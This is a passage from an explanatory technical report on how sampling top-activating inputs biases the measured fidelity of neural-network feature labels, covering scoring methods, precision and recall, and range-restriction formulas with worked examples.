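# Range restriction in the validation of feature labels: how the choice of test inputs distorts measured fidelity

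## Feature labels and the scores used to test them

A feature label is a short description of the inputs that make one internal quantity of a neural network take a high value. Examples are "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" and "misspelled words". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, now produce hundreds of thousands of labels. A language model writes the labels, and the same model or another one grades them using a sample of test inputs. The same label can get different grades on different samples.

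### Neurons, learned features and sparse activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, layer by layer. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, called its activation on that token. Many neurons are active on more than one topic. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mix that no short label covers.

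The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that takes a layer's activations on one token, a list of numbers $x$, and re-expresses them as a sum of many more parts. The size of part $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$. A decoder then adds the parts back together to approximate $x$. Training penalises the error of that approximation and also the total size of the parts, which drives most of them to exactly zero on any given token. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* splits a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 parts in this way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their smallest autoencoder had 1,048,576 parts, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so the average part was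 active on fewer than one token in 3,400.

A *feature* can be a neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons), or one unit of a sparse autoencoder. Testing a label requires only that the feature produce one number for each input.

A feature that is active on one token in a thousand has 999,000 zeros and 1,000 positive values over a million tokens. Many of the positive values are weak and a few are strong. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a simple stand-in for the distributions of real features, half of them lie below 0.7 and the largest is around 7.5. Over all tokens, the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.045, so the largest value is more than 160 standard deviations above the mean.

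A feature's strong and weak activations can also occur on different content. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activates, more weakly, on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

### How a label gets written

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later work follows. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

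To label a network's features, researchers first run a corpus through the network and record every feature's activation on every token. Bills and colleagues used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, while Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used ten million tokens of web text. For each feature, they then collect excerpts on which it is active. Bills and colleagues took the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations, and Paulo and colleagues took forty shorter ones. A language model, called the explainer, reads these excerpts with some indication of where the feature is active and writes the label, a sentence about what the excerpts have in common.

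The last step is to grade the label. A scorer, which may be a language model or a person, receives the label and a new set of excerpts and tries to identify where the feature is active. The explainer should not have seen these excerpts, because a label could otherwise score well by describing patterns that occur only in the examples used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles for labelling and another for scoring, with about 500,000 tokens in each, and has two language models grade each other's labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, both to write some of their labels and to score them, and they acknowledge that it may favour its own work.

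Holding out test excerpts guards against overfitting but does not correct for how the excerpts were selected, because an excerpt the explainer has not seen can still be among those that activate the feature most strongly.

### The main scores

The simplest score is the match rate, which is the share of the highest-activating inputs that a judge says the label fits. Studies with human raters favour it partly because the judge needs no training and never has to think about numbers.

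Simulation asks for more. The scorer reads the label and predicts an activation for every token in the test excerpts. These predictions are the simulated activations. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $\hat a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

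The correlation $r$ between simulated and actual activations is 1 when the two rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all excerpts into a single correlation, and that $r$ stays the same if every simulated activation is multiplied by the same positive constant or has the same constant added to it. A simulator can therefore score well by matching the pattern of activations without matching their scale. Both terms in the denominator of $r$ measure spread within the test sample, so the score depends on which tokens are in the sample as well as on the label.

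Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier because, they argue, most of the variation in a very sparse feature's activation comes from whether the feature is active at all. They use two such tests, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had described in 2024. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on true cases and on false ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Another common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random true case above a random false one.

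Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as the cheaper form of simulation. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Fuzzing has its own weakness, because the wrongly marked passages have to be made artificially and can differ from the correctly marked ones in their number of marks. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels. The false cases carried 3.6 marks on average and the true ones 1.9. A rule that ignored the label and counted marks, knowing how many the false cases carried, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. Chen then rebuilt the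 passages so that the marks no longer revealed which were false. Only one of the original scorers was still available for a rerun, and its score barely changed, so that model had probably not been counting marks. Even so, a high fuzzing score on the original passages is weak evidence for a label, because a rule can score higher without reading the label.

### Precision and recall

Behind the yes-or-no scores lies a count of four kinds of input. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose that this happens on 1,000 tokens in a million, that "stop" occurs 4,000 times in all, and that the label reads simply "the word 'stop'". The numbers are invented, but they give a typical picture of a label that is too broad:

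| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 1,000 (true positives) | 3,000 (false positives) |
| Label does not fit | 0 (false negatives) | 996,000 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of active inputs that the label fits, or true positives divided by the total of the left-hand column. Here it is 1,000 out of 1,000, or 1. Precision is the share of fitting inputs on which the feature is active, or true positives divided by the total of the top row. Here it is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 0.25. A label can also be too narrow. If the label "'stop' after 'don't'" fits 600 of the active tokens and nothing else, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.6. Accuracy is not very useful for features this rare, because a label that fits nothing would be right on 99.9% of tokens.

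The names of these scores vary between papers. The definitions above treat the label as a prediction of the activation, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Some authors instead treat the feature as a detector of the concept in the label, which swaps precision and recall. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is present when the feature is active, which is recall as defined above. They use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably the feature is active on text that matches the label, which is precision, and they report that it is harder to measure.

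"Active" also needs a cut-off. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count any activation above zero. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng count only a top fraction, such as the highest 5%, and show that the match rate on top-activating inputs then equals recall. But this is recall for only the strongest activations, and a label may fit those far better than it fits the rest. The match rate also does not use the right-hand column of the table.

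### Choosing the test inputs

Grading every input is rarely practical. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check one label against a full image dataset costs about $600. Researchers therefore grade a sample, drawn in one of four ways.

Top-only sampling takes just the inputs with the highest activations. In most crowd-sourced studies of vision networks, raters see only the images that activate a neuron most and judge how well the label matches them. Methods for writing labels often use the same kind of sample. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes that one well-known method for vision neurons looks at the top 15 images (0.03% of the dataset) and another at the top 100 (0.2%).

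Top-and-random sampling, which is usually used with simulation, adds random inputs from the corpus to those that activate the feature most strongly. Huang and colleagues report that Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten excerpts, five containing top activations and five chosen at random. Anthropic's studies of sparse autoencoder features, including that of Templeton and colleagues, also used top-and-random samples. Paulo and colleagues write that researchers knowingly accept the bias in this mixture because simulation takes a lot of compute and a small test rich in strong activations gives less noisy results. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, meaning that according to GPT-4 the labels accounted for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". That claim is narrower than a claim about fidelity, which is how well a label predicts a feature's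 activations over a stated population of inputs.

Detection and fuzzing take little enough compute to allow a broader test, and studies that rely on them tend to take equal numbers of inputs from each band of activation strength. Paulo and colleagues sort a feature's active excerpts by strength, divide the list into ten bands, take ten excerpts from each and add a hundred on which the feature is inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 active examples across four bands and 50 random inactive ones. It also includes a harder test that uses inactive examples on which a similar feature is active. If every band holds the same number of active inputs, as tenths and quarters of a sorted list do, then taking equal numbers per band reproduces the feature's own mix of weak and strong activations. Such a sample still distorts the balance between active and inactive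 inputs, because half the test inputs are active, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in the corpus. Taking equal numbers from bands of equal width along the activation scale would also over-represent strong activations, because the top bands hold few inputs.

Uniform sampling gives every input the same chance. Studies come closest to it when judgments cost almost nothing, because the dataset already carries annotations or because a model can supply them, and then they can often use every input. With paid raters it mostly fails. Concepts are rare, and a small random sample may contain no example of the one in question. (Weighted sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so, is a way round this.)

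For the feature with 1,000 active tokens in a million, whose positive activations average 1, a test on 100 tokens would look roughly like this:

| Scheme | Active tokens among the 100 | Strength of the active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-only | 100 | above 2.3 (the strongest tenth) |
| Top-and-random, half each | 50 | above 3.0 (the strongest twentieth) |
| Equal bands, plus as many inactive tokens | 50 | the whole range |
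| Uniform | 0.1 on average | the whole range |

Nine times out of ten, the uniform sample would contain no active token at all.

### Range restriction

Psychologists know this kind of problem from admissions tests. Suppose a college wants to know whether its entrance test predicts first-year grades. It has grades only for the students it admitted, and it admitted them because they did well on the test. Among all applicants, the correlation between test scores and grades might be 0.6. If the college admits the top fifth, and scores and grades follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the correlation among admitted students is only about 0.33. The test is just as good as before, but the admitted students differ less in their scores, so the scores account for less of the difference in their grades. Statisticians call it range restriction when the way someone selected a sample reduces a variable's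 spread. The reverse is range enhancement. If the college compared only its best and worst applicants, the spread would be too wide and the correlation too high.

A researcher who tests a label on top-activating inputs is also selecting on one of the two variables in the correlation, but this differs from the admissions case in two ways. Selecting the best applicants narrows the spread of test scores, whereas the hundred strongest activations of the one-in-a-thousand feature have a standard deviation of about 1, more than twenty times the figure for all tokens. Also, a match rate is not a correlation. The admissions case alone therefore cannot show whether choosing high-activation inputs makes a label look better or worse than it is.

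## Deciding which inputs a label must describe

To say that a test overstates a label's fidelity, we need to know the label's true fidelity, which depends on the set of inputs the label has to describe.

In 2023, Anthropic found a feature in a one-layer language model and labelled it "Arabic script". Arabic tokens make up 98% of the tokens on which the feature's activation is above 5, but only 81% of all the tokens on which it is active. Over 40 million tokens of text, the correlation between its activation and a computed score for Arabic script is 0.74. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Reporting 98% as the Arabic share of all active tokens would overstate that share by 17 percentage points.

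### Five possible targets

Whoever tests a label has to choose a target population, the inputs over which the label is supposed to hold. Five choices cover most of what researchers want from labels:

| Target | What the label must describe | A use that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | Inputs above a stated cut-off | An alarm that goes off only above that cut-off |
| All nonzero activations | Every input on which the feature is active | Reading a list of the features active on a passage |
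| All inputs in a corpus | Active and inactive inputs, in their natural proportions | Predicting from a text whether the feature will be active |
| All inputs met in use | The same, for the text a deployed model receives | Relying on the label in a product |
| Inputs weighted by effect | Each input in proportion to how much the feature changes the output there | Explaining the model's behaviour |

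One formula covers three of the rows. Let $L(x)$ be 1 if the label fits input $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w(x)$ be the importance of that input. The share of what matters that the label fits is

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,L(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}.$$

If $w$ is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it, $R_w$ is the match rate. If $w$ is 1 wherever the feature is active, $R_w$ is recall. If $w$ measures how much the output changes when a researcher removes the feature, $R_w$ is recall weighted by effect.

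$R_w$ is not enough for the two remaining targets because it gives no weight to inputs on which the feature is inactive. In a set of random examples, the Arabic feature is inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature is active in exactly those places. Someone who expected the first feature to be active on all Arabic text would be wrong there, and no test on active tokens could reveal the error. Precision and correlation do reflect such errors if the sample contains them.

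### The case for the strongest activations

Most published labels describe the top of the range, and there are good reasons for this. One comes from geometry. Suppose that a layer's activations $x$ are a sum of directions $d_j$, each multiplied by the strength $s_j$ with which the network represents feature $j$. A sparse autoencoder then computes the activation of feature $i$ from

$$w_i \cdot x = s_i\,(w_i \cdot d_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j).$$

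The first term is the signal and the second is interference from other features. An autoencoder with 4,096 directions in a space of 512 dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular, so the interference is rarely exactly zero. The offset $b_i$ removes much of the interference, but the rest can activate a feature weakly on unrelated text. To activate it strongly, several other features would have to push in the same direction by chance. A strong activation is therefore better evidence than a weak one that the feature's own content is present.

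Each strong activation also affects the model's output more than a weak one does. In a one-layer model this follows almost directly, because a feature's contribution to the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. Anthropic concludes that interpreting large activations correctly matters most, but adds that for deeper models the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics.

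Templeton and colleagues offer a further defence. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and they have observed that rounding them down to zero can make a feature more specific without much harm to the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$. If that holds generally, ignoring the bottom of the range loses little. But removing the weak activations creates a new feature, and testing a label on that feature doesn't validate it for the original, which still has them.

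Finally, for some purposes a label only needs to describe the top of the activation range. If an engineer sets an alarm at an activation of 5, what the feature does at 0.5 is irrelevant to whether the alarm is good.

The strength of these reasons depends on whether a real feature's top examples are stable, what its weaker activations contain, and how much of its total effect comes from its strongest activations.

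### The top examples depend on the corpus

Which inputs activate a feature most depends on the corpus as well as the feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the corpus can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, two Wikipedia datasets, and online novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, they sorted each source's sentences by activation and read the top ten.

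On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they recounted events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have seen a clear, consistent pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

The neuron was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons and, as controls, 33 random directions and 29 random groups of ten sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of ten top-activating sentences and in only 14% of the random groups, so the patterns were real. But the patterns changed with the source, and neurons had an average of 2.5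 distinct patterns each. Random directions had patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases. A label's close fit to the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the network makes special use of the quantity the label describes.

Part of the explanation is that each source occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other. Go far enough in any direction, and the last ten sentences will often be neighbours. Unusual sentences also turn up again and again. In the Quora set, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest took 48% of all top-ten places, and one about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. (Removing the outliers did not make the illusion go away.)

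In the same study, the team got a more encouraging result by looking at the whole range of activations. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, they split the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single source and for 1.9% in all four sources. The 1.9% is a small share but far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do have a relation to a word that holds across corpora.

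These 2021 results concern neurons that are active to some degree on every sentence, and the four sources are narrower than a modern web corpus. Sparse features seem less sensitive to the choice of corpus. Paulo and colleagues labelled features of Google's Gemma 2 9B model using two corpora and got median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. Individual labels could still differ, however, and the corpus also determines which features a researcher sees at all. In ten million tokens from the first corpus, 15% of the features in a large autoencoder were never active, compared with 1% in the second, which was closer to the autoencoder's training data.

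### What the weaker activations contain

Even the weakest activations of the Arabic feature carry information about whether a token is Arabic. Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active, about 190 times its 0.13% share of the training tokens. The other three quarters of these tokens do not fit the label, which counts against it.

A second feature in the same study, which Anthropic labelled as DNA sequences, shows that apparent errors at weak activations can come from the test rather than the label. The feature's weak activations were often on text that an automatic test did not recognise as DNA. The researchers read a grid of examples from several activation levels and found that the text was DNA in all but two of the disagreements. The test accepted only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it rejected sequences with spaces or punctuation in them.

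Individual features chosen because they are easy to check don't show what is typical, so one of the researchers rated 412 activation bands from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The bands divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal steps. The team covered the whole range because its earlier work had concentrated on top examples, where many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one. The median band from a sparse autoencoder feature scored 12 out of 14. The median score for neurons was 0, because the rater could not form a hypothesis about them. Even for the autoencoder features, higher bands were more consistent with the proposed meaning than lower ones.

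Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 on a much larger model, with the language model Claude 3 Opus as the judge. For each of four features, it rated how well the text matched the label at about 1,000 activations. All the strong activations matched closely, and the match loosened as the activations weakened. The team had picked these features for their straightforward meanings, so other features may well do worse.

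They suggest several reasons for the decline, which have different consequences for a label. If the cause is interference, or an autoencoder that has not separated features cleanly, weak activations are noise and a label could reasonably ignore them. But if activation strength represents the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is, weak activations are part of the feature's meaning and a label that leaves them out is too narrow. Their examples fit the second kind of explanation better. The feature for transit infrastructure, such as trains, tunnels and bridges, is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. These instructions are an odd fit for a label about transport, but they are recognisably related to it.

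Activation strength may even distinguish one meaning from another. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues measure how far apart a unit's whole distributions of activation are for different concepts. A unit that is weakly active on one concept and strongly active on another would count as mixed under an active-or-inactive test, although its values distinguish the two. A good label for such a unit would have to mention both concepts and specify which one activates it more strongly.

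Ratings by band also leave out how many inputs each band holds. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point and asks for the share of activations in each band to appear next to the examples. The one-in-a-thousand feature from the previous section has exponentially distributed activations that reach about 7.5. If a researcher cuts that range into 11 equal bands, about half of the active tokens fall into the lowest one. A chart on which the label holds in the upper half of the range would look reassuring, but that half contains only about 2% of the active tokens.

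### How much of the effect lies at the top

Which inputs a label must describe depends on how much the feature affects the model on those inputs, as well as on how many there are. If the strongest activations accounted for nearly all of the feature's effect on the model, a label that fitted only those would still explain most of that effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting one neuron to zero, running the validation images again, and recording the change in accuracy and in loss (the error that training minimises) for each image. The neuron's impact on an image is the average of the two changes, each taken as a fraction of the network's total. The paper then sorted the images by activation and added up the size of the impact, starting from the highest activation.

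| Images, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

These are averages over all layers. The top tenth of images accounts for 39% of the impact in the last group of layers and 12% in the first layer, barely more than the 10% an even split would give.

The table partly supports both sides. An image in the top 0.2% has more than seven times the impact of an average image, as the defenders of strong activations would expect. But these images are so few that together they carry 1.5% of the total impact, and well-known labelling methods for vision neurons use no more than these images. The measure does favour the weaker images in one respect, because it adds up absolute values and so counts an image on which the neuron slightly harms the prediction as much as one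 on which it slightly helps.

The percentages do not carry over directly to sparse features. Setting a feature to zero where it is already zero changes nothing. For a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, the top 0.2% of tokens includes every active one and therefore the whole of the effect. The fair comparison is with the share of *active* tokens. If the effect is proportional to activation, the exponential stand-in gives an estimate. The strongest fraction $q$ of active tokens carries a share

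$$q\,(1 - \ln q)$$

of the total effect. The top 20 of the 1,000 active tokens carry about 10%, the top tenth carries 33%, and the weakest half carries 15%. On these assumptions one could ignore the weakest half at a modest cost, but a page of top examples would still miss nine-tenths of what the feature does. A real feature with a longer tail of strong activations would have more of its effect at the top.

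Weighting inputs by effect also doesn't identify what the effect is. A label describes the text on which a feature is active, and this can differ from what the feature makes the model write. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent describe the two separately. Among the features for which both descriptions were reliable, 70.7% had inputs and effects with different meanings. They give the example of a feature that is active on words for cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The label "cats" could fit all of this feature's inputs, even when they are weighted by effect, without describing the effect. Explaining the model's behaviour therefore requires a description of the output as well as a better-weighted sample of inputs.

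### Labels written from the top and from the whole range

The choice of examples also affects the label the explainer writes. Paulo and colleagues gave the same language model different kinds of examples for more than 500 features. One condition used only top-activating examples, another used a random sample of all active ones, and a third used an equal number from each tenth of the activation range. They then scored all the labels on their usual test sample, which mixes inactive passages with active ones from every tenth.

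| Examples that the explainer saw | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random active | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Using only top examples lowers the average score slightly, by two to four points, and scores vary far more than that between individual features. Labels from top examples were better at rejecting inactive passages and worse at recognising active ones, especially in the weakest tenths. In this report's terms, they tended to have higher precision and lower recall. All the labels did worse on weak activations, but for labels from the whole range, scores fell less.

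The choice of examples shown to the explainer can greatly raise or lower the score of a single feature's label. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For another feature, the top examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. With random examples, the explainer missed this pattern and wrote a label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54, close to guessing.

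The food example is this study's best evidence for writing labels from the top range. Strong activations can reveal a pattern that a random sample hides, and the label they suggested also held for weaker activations. But the researchers needed the broad test to establish this. If they had scored both labels only on the most active passages, they would not have seen the buffer label fail on Buffy. Paulo and colleagues make the same complaint about the common practice of writing labels from top examples and then grading them on a small part of the range.

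The examples used to write a label can therefore come from a different source than those used to test it. A researcher may give the explainer whichever examples produce the best label, but the test inputs should represent the target.

### What studies did in 2026

Work from 2026 treats meaning in a more sophisticated way than the first automated labels did, but much of it still starts from strong activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts that activate it most, taken from a mixture of chat conversations and web pages, then divides those texts into groups and labels each group separately. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had around five meanings each, and those in two smaller models had between two and three, so even the strongest activations can be too varied for a single label. Each new label describes a narrower set of high-activation texts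 than the old one did, and none of them covers the weaker activations.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses even more on the highest activations. It trains a model to write labels. A language model writes several texts that fit a proposed label, the target model processes them, and the reward depends on the highest activation that any of them produces, so texts that fail to activate the feature do not lower the reward. The method finds more specific labels. For one feature it proposed a label about the programming language Dart, and a text written to that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6. A text written to the existing label, which described code and web development in general, did not activate the feature at all.

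The Dart result also shows that the highest activations in a corpus need not be near the highest that the feature can reach. But "some text that fits this label activates the feature strongly" is a weak requirement for validating a label. It implies little about how often fitting texts activate the feature, and nothing about whether the feature is also active on other texts. In separate tests on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained model's labels had a generative accuracy of 46%, compared with 21% for the ordinary labels. Generative accuracy measures how well texts written from a label trigger the feature. This is a real improvement, but many texts that fit the trained model's labels may still not activate the feature.

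Other recent methods use a wider range of evidence. The agent in *From Input to Output* writes texts that should activate the feature and closely related texts that should not, and a label passes only if at least 80% of each kind behave as predicted. This tests the boundary of a label, which top examples cannot do. But a language model wrote the texts, so the result doesn't estimate how well the label would do on any corpus or any product's traffic. Kim and colleagues have experts read a feature's activating examples, work out the pattern and compare it with several labels. They then check their judgment against scores that also use inactive text. In this system, a label is good if it captures what the activating examples have in common, so the verdict depends on how much of the range those examples cover.

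Readers who look up a feature will often see a label derived from the top of its activation range. On Neuronpedia, for instance, a feature of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "Interval", and the page lists the labelling method as "np_max-act". Nothing in the one-word label shows how far down the range it applies.

### What a top-only result supports

A researcher can legitimately claim that "this label fits 19 of the feature's 20 strongest activations in ten million tokens of web text." The claim needs no correction for selection and has no sampling error, because the researcher tested every input it describes. The only uncertainty is whether the judge was right about which activations the label fits.

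A claim that a label describes a feature's strongest activations has to state the size of the corpus and the kind of text in it. The 20 strongest activations in a billion tokens will be stronger than those in ten million and may have different content, and a different kind of text may also change which inputs rank highest. A fixed cut-off is more comparable across corpora than a rank, because "above an activation of 5" picks out the same part of the feature's range in any corpus, though the text that falls there can still change. If there are too many inputs above the cut-off to grade, a random sample of them is enough, with ordinary sampling error.

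Leaving out the details and writing only "this feature detects Arabic script" introduces distortion, because people use such a sentence in ways that the top 20 cannot support. Someone reading a list of active features would take a faint activation as a sign of Arabic and be wrong three times in four. Someone who saw the feature inactive might conclude that there was no Arabic, when the word was "al-" and a neighbouring feature had activated instead. Both readers are applying the label to ordinary text at whatever activation they find. For a label that will serve as a feature's name, the sensible default target is therefore a whole corpus that resembles the text on which people will use it. Researchers can choose a narrower target, provided that they name it when they publish the score.

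## What testing only on top-activating inputs does to each score

When a score computed only on top-activating inputs is used to estimate fidelity over a whole corpus, the direction of the error depends on the score. A correlation comes out too low in the textbook case of range restriction, but a match rate usually comes out too high, often by a wide margin.

### The effect of selection on a correlation

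The statistician Karl Pearson discussed range restriction as early as 1903 (Le and Schmidt, 2006, *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*). No published study appears to apply the resulting formulas to feature labels, so the application here is a derivation and is only as reliable as its assumptions.

The activation corresponds to the test score in the admissions example, because researchers know it for every token and use it to choose which tokens to test. The simulated activation, or a judge's verdict on whether the label fits, corresponds to the grades, because it exists only for the chosen tokens.

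Let $x$ be the activation and $y$ the simulated activation, and suppose that over the whole population

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + e,$$

where $e$ is the scatter around the line. The derivation needs the slope $\beta$ and the variance of the scatter, $\sigma_e^2$, to be the same at every level of activation. It also needs selection to depend on $x$ alone. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, name the same conditions. If they hold, choosing tokens by activation changes how widely $x$ varies but leaves $\beta$ and $\sigma_e^2$ alone.

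The regression has to predict the simulated activation $y$ from the actual activation $x$, even though a label is meant to predict $x$. This is because selecting inputs by $x$ changes the distribution of $x$ at a given value of $y$, but not the distribution of $y$ at a given value of $x$.

Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the activation in the population and $u\sigma_x$ its standard deviation in the sample, so that $u$ is the spread ratio: below 1 for range restriction and above 1 for range enhancement. The squared correlation is the share of the variance of $y$ that the line accounts for. In the population and in the sample it is

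$$R^2 = \frac{\beta^2\sigma_x^2}{\beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad r^2 = \frac{u^2\beta^2\sigma_x^2}{u^2\beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Now measure $y$ in units that make its population variance 1. Then $\beta^2\sigma_x^2 = R^2$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1 - R^2$, and for a positive correlation the second expression becomes

$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}}.$$

An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

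$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = u\,\frac{R}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}.$$

Each side is a ratio of signal to noise, and selection multiplies that ratio by $u$.

The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between the two scores is 0.66 in the full group. Among people with an SAT score above 1200, $u$ is 0.51 and the correlation is 0.43. The formula gives 0.41 for this group.

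Label testing fits the theory better than hiring does in one respect. Le and Schmidt point out that employers rarely select on a single recorded score. They also use references and unquantified impressions, so the variable they actually selected on is usually missing from the data. A researcher who picks individual tokens by activation selects on activation alone and has its value for every token.

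If activations followed a normal distribution, $u$ would depend only on the share of tokens kept. Let $z$ be the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and let $\lambda$ be the height of the normal curve at $z$ divided by the share kept. Then

$$u^2 = 1 + z\lambda - \lambda^2.$$

For the top 1%, $z$ is 2.33 and $\lambda$ is 2.67, which makes $u$ about 0.31. A population correlation of 0.50 then falls to about 0.18.

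| Tokens kept | $u$ | $r$ when $R$ = 0.50 | $r$ when $R$ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The label is equally good in every row, but restricting the test from all tokens to the top tenth lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.23. Making the sample a hundred times more selective lowers it by only another 0.08.

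The table could be a rough guide for units like the BERT neurons in the previous section, which take some value on every sentence, but it is a poor guide for sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes its features as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large activations are much more common than in a normal distribution.

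### The match rate on the same tokens

Take a sparse feature that is active on 1,000 tokens in a million, and call the 100 strongest activations high. These invented counts show where its label fits:

| | 100 high activations | 900 other activations | 999,000 inactive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 95 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Label does not fit | 5 | 650 | 997,500 |

A judge who sees only the 100 strongest tokens reports a match rate of 0.95. Over all active tokens, the label fits 345 out of 1,000, so recall is 0.345. It fits 1,845 tokens in all, of which 345 are active, so precision is 0.19. Treat both activation and fit as yes-or-no variables, and the correlation between them is

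$$\frac{N\,T - A\,F}{\sqrt{A\,(N-A)\,F\,(N-F)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $A$ the number on which the feature is active, $F$ the number that the label fits, and $T$ the number for which both are true. With $N$ = 1,000,000, $A$ = 1,000, $F$ = 1,845 and $T$ = 345, the correlation is about 0.25.

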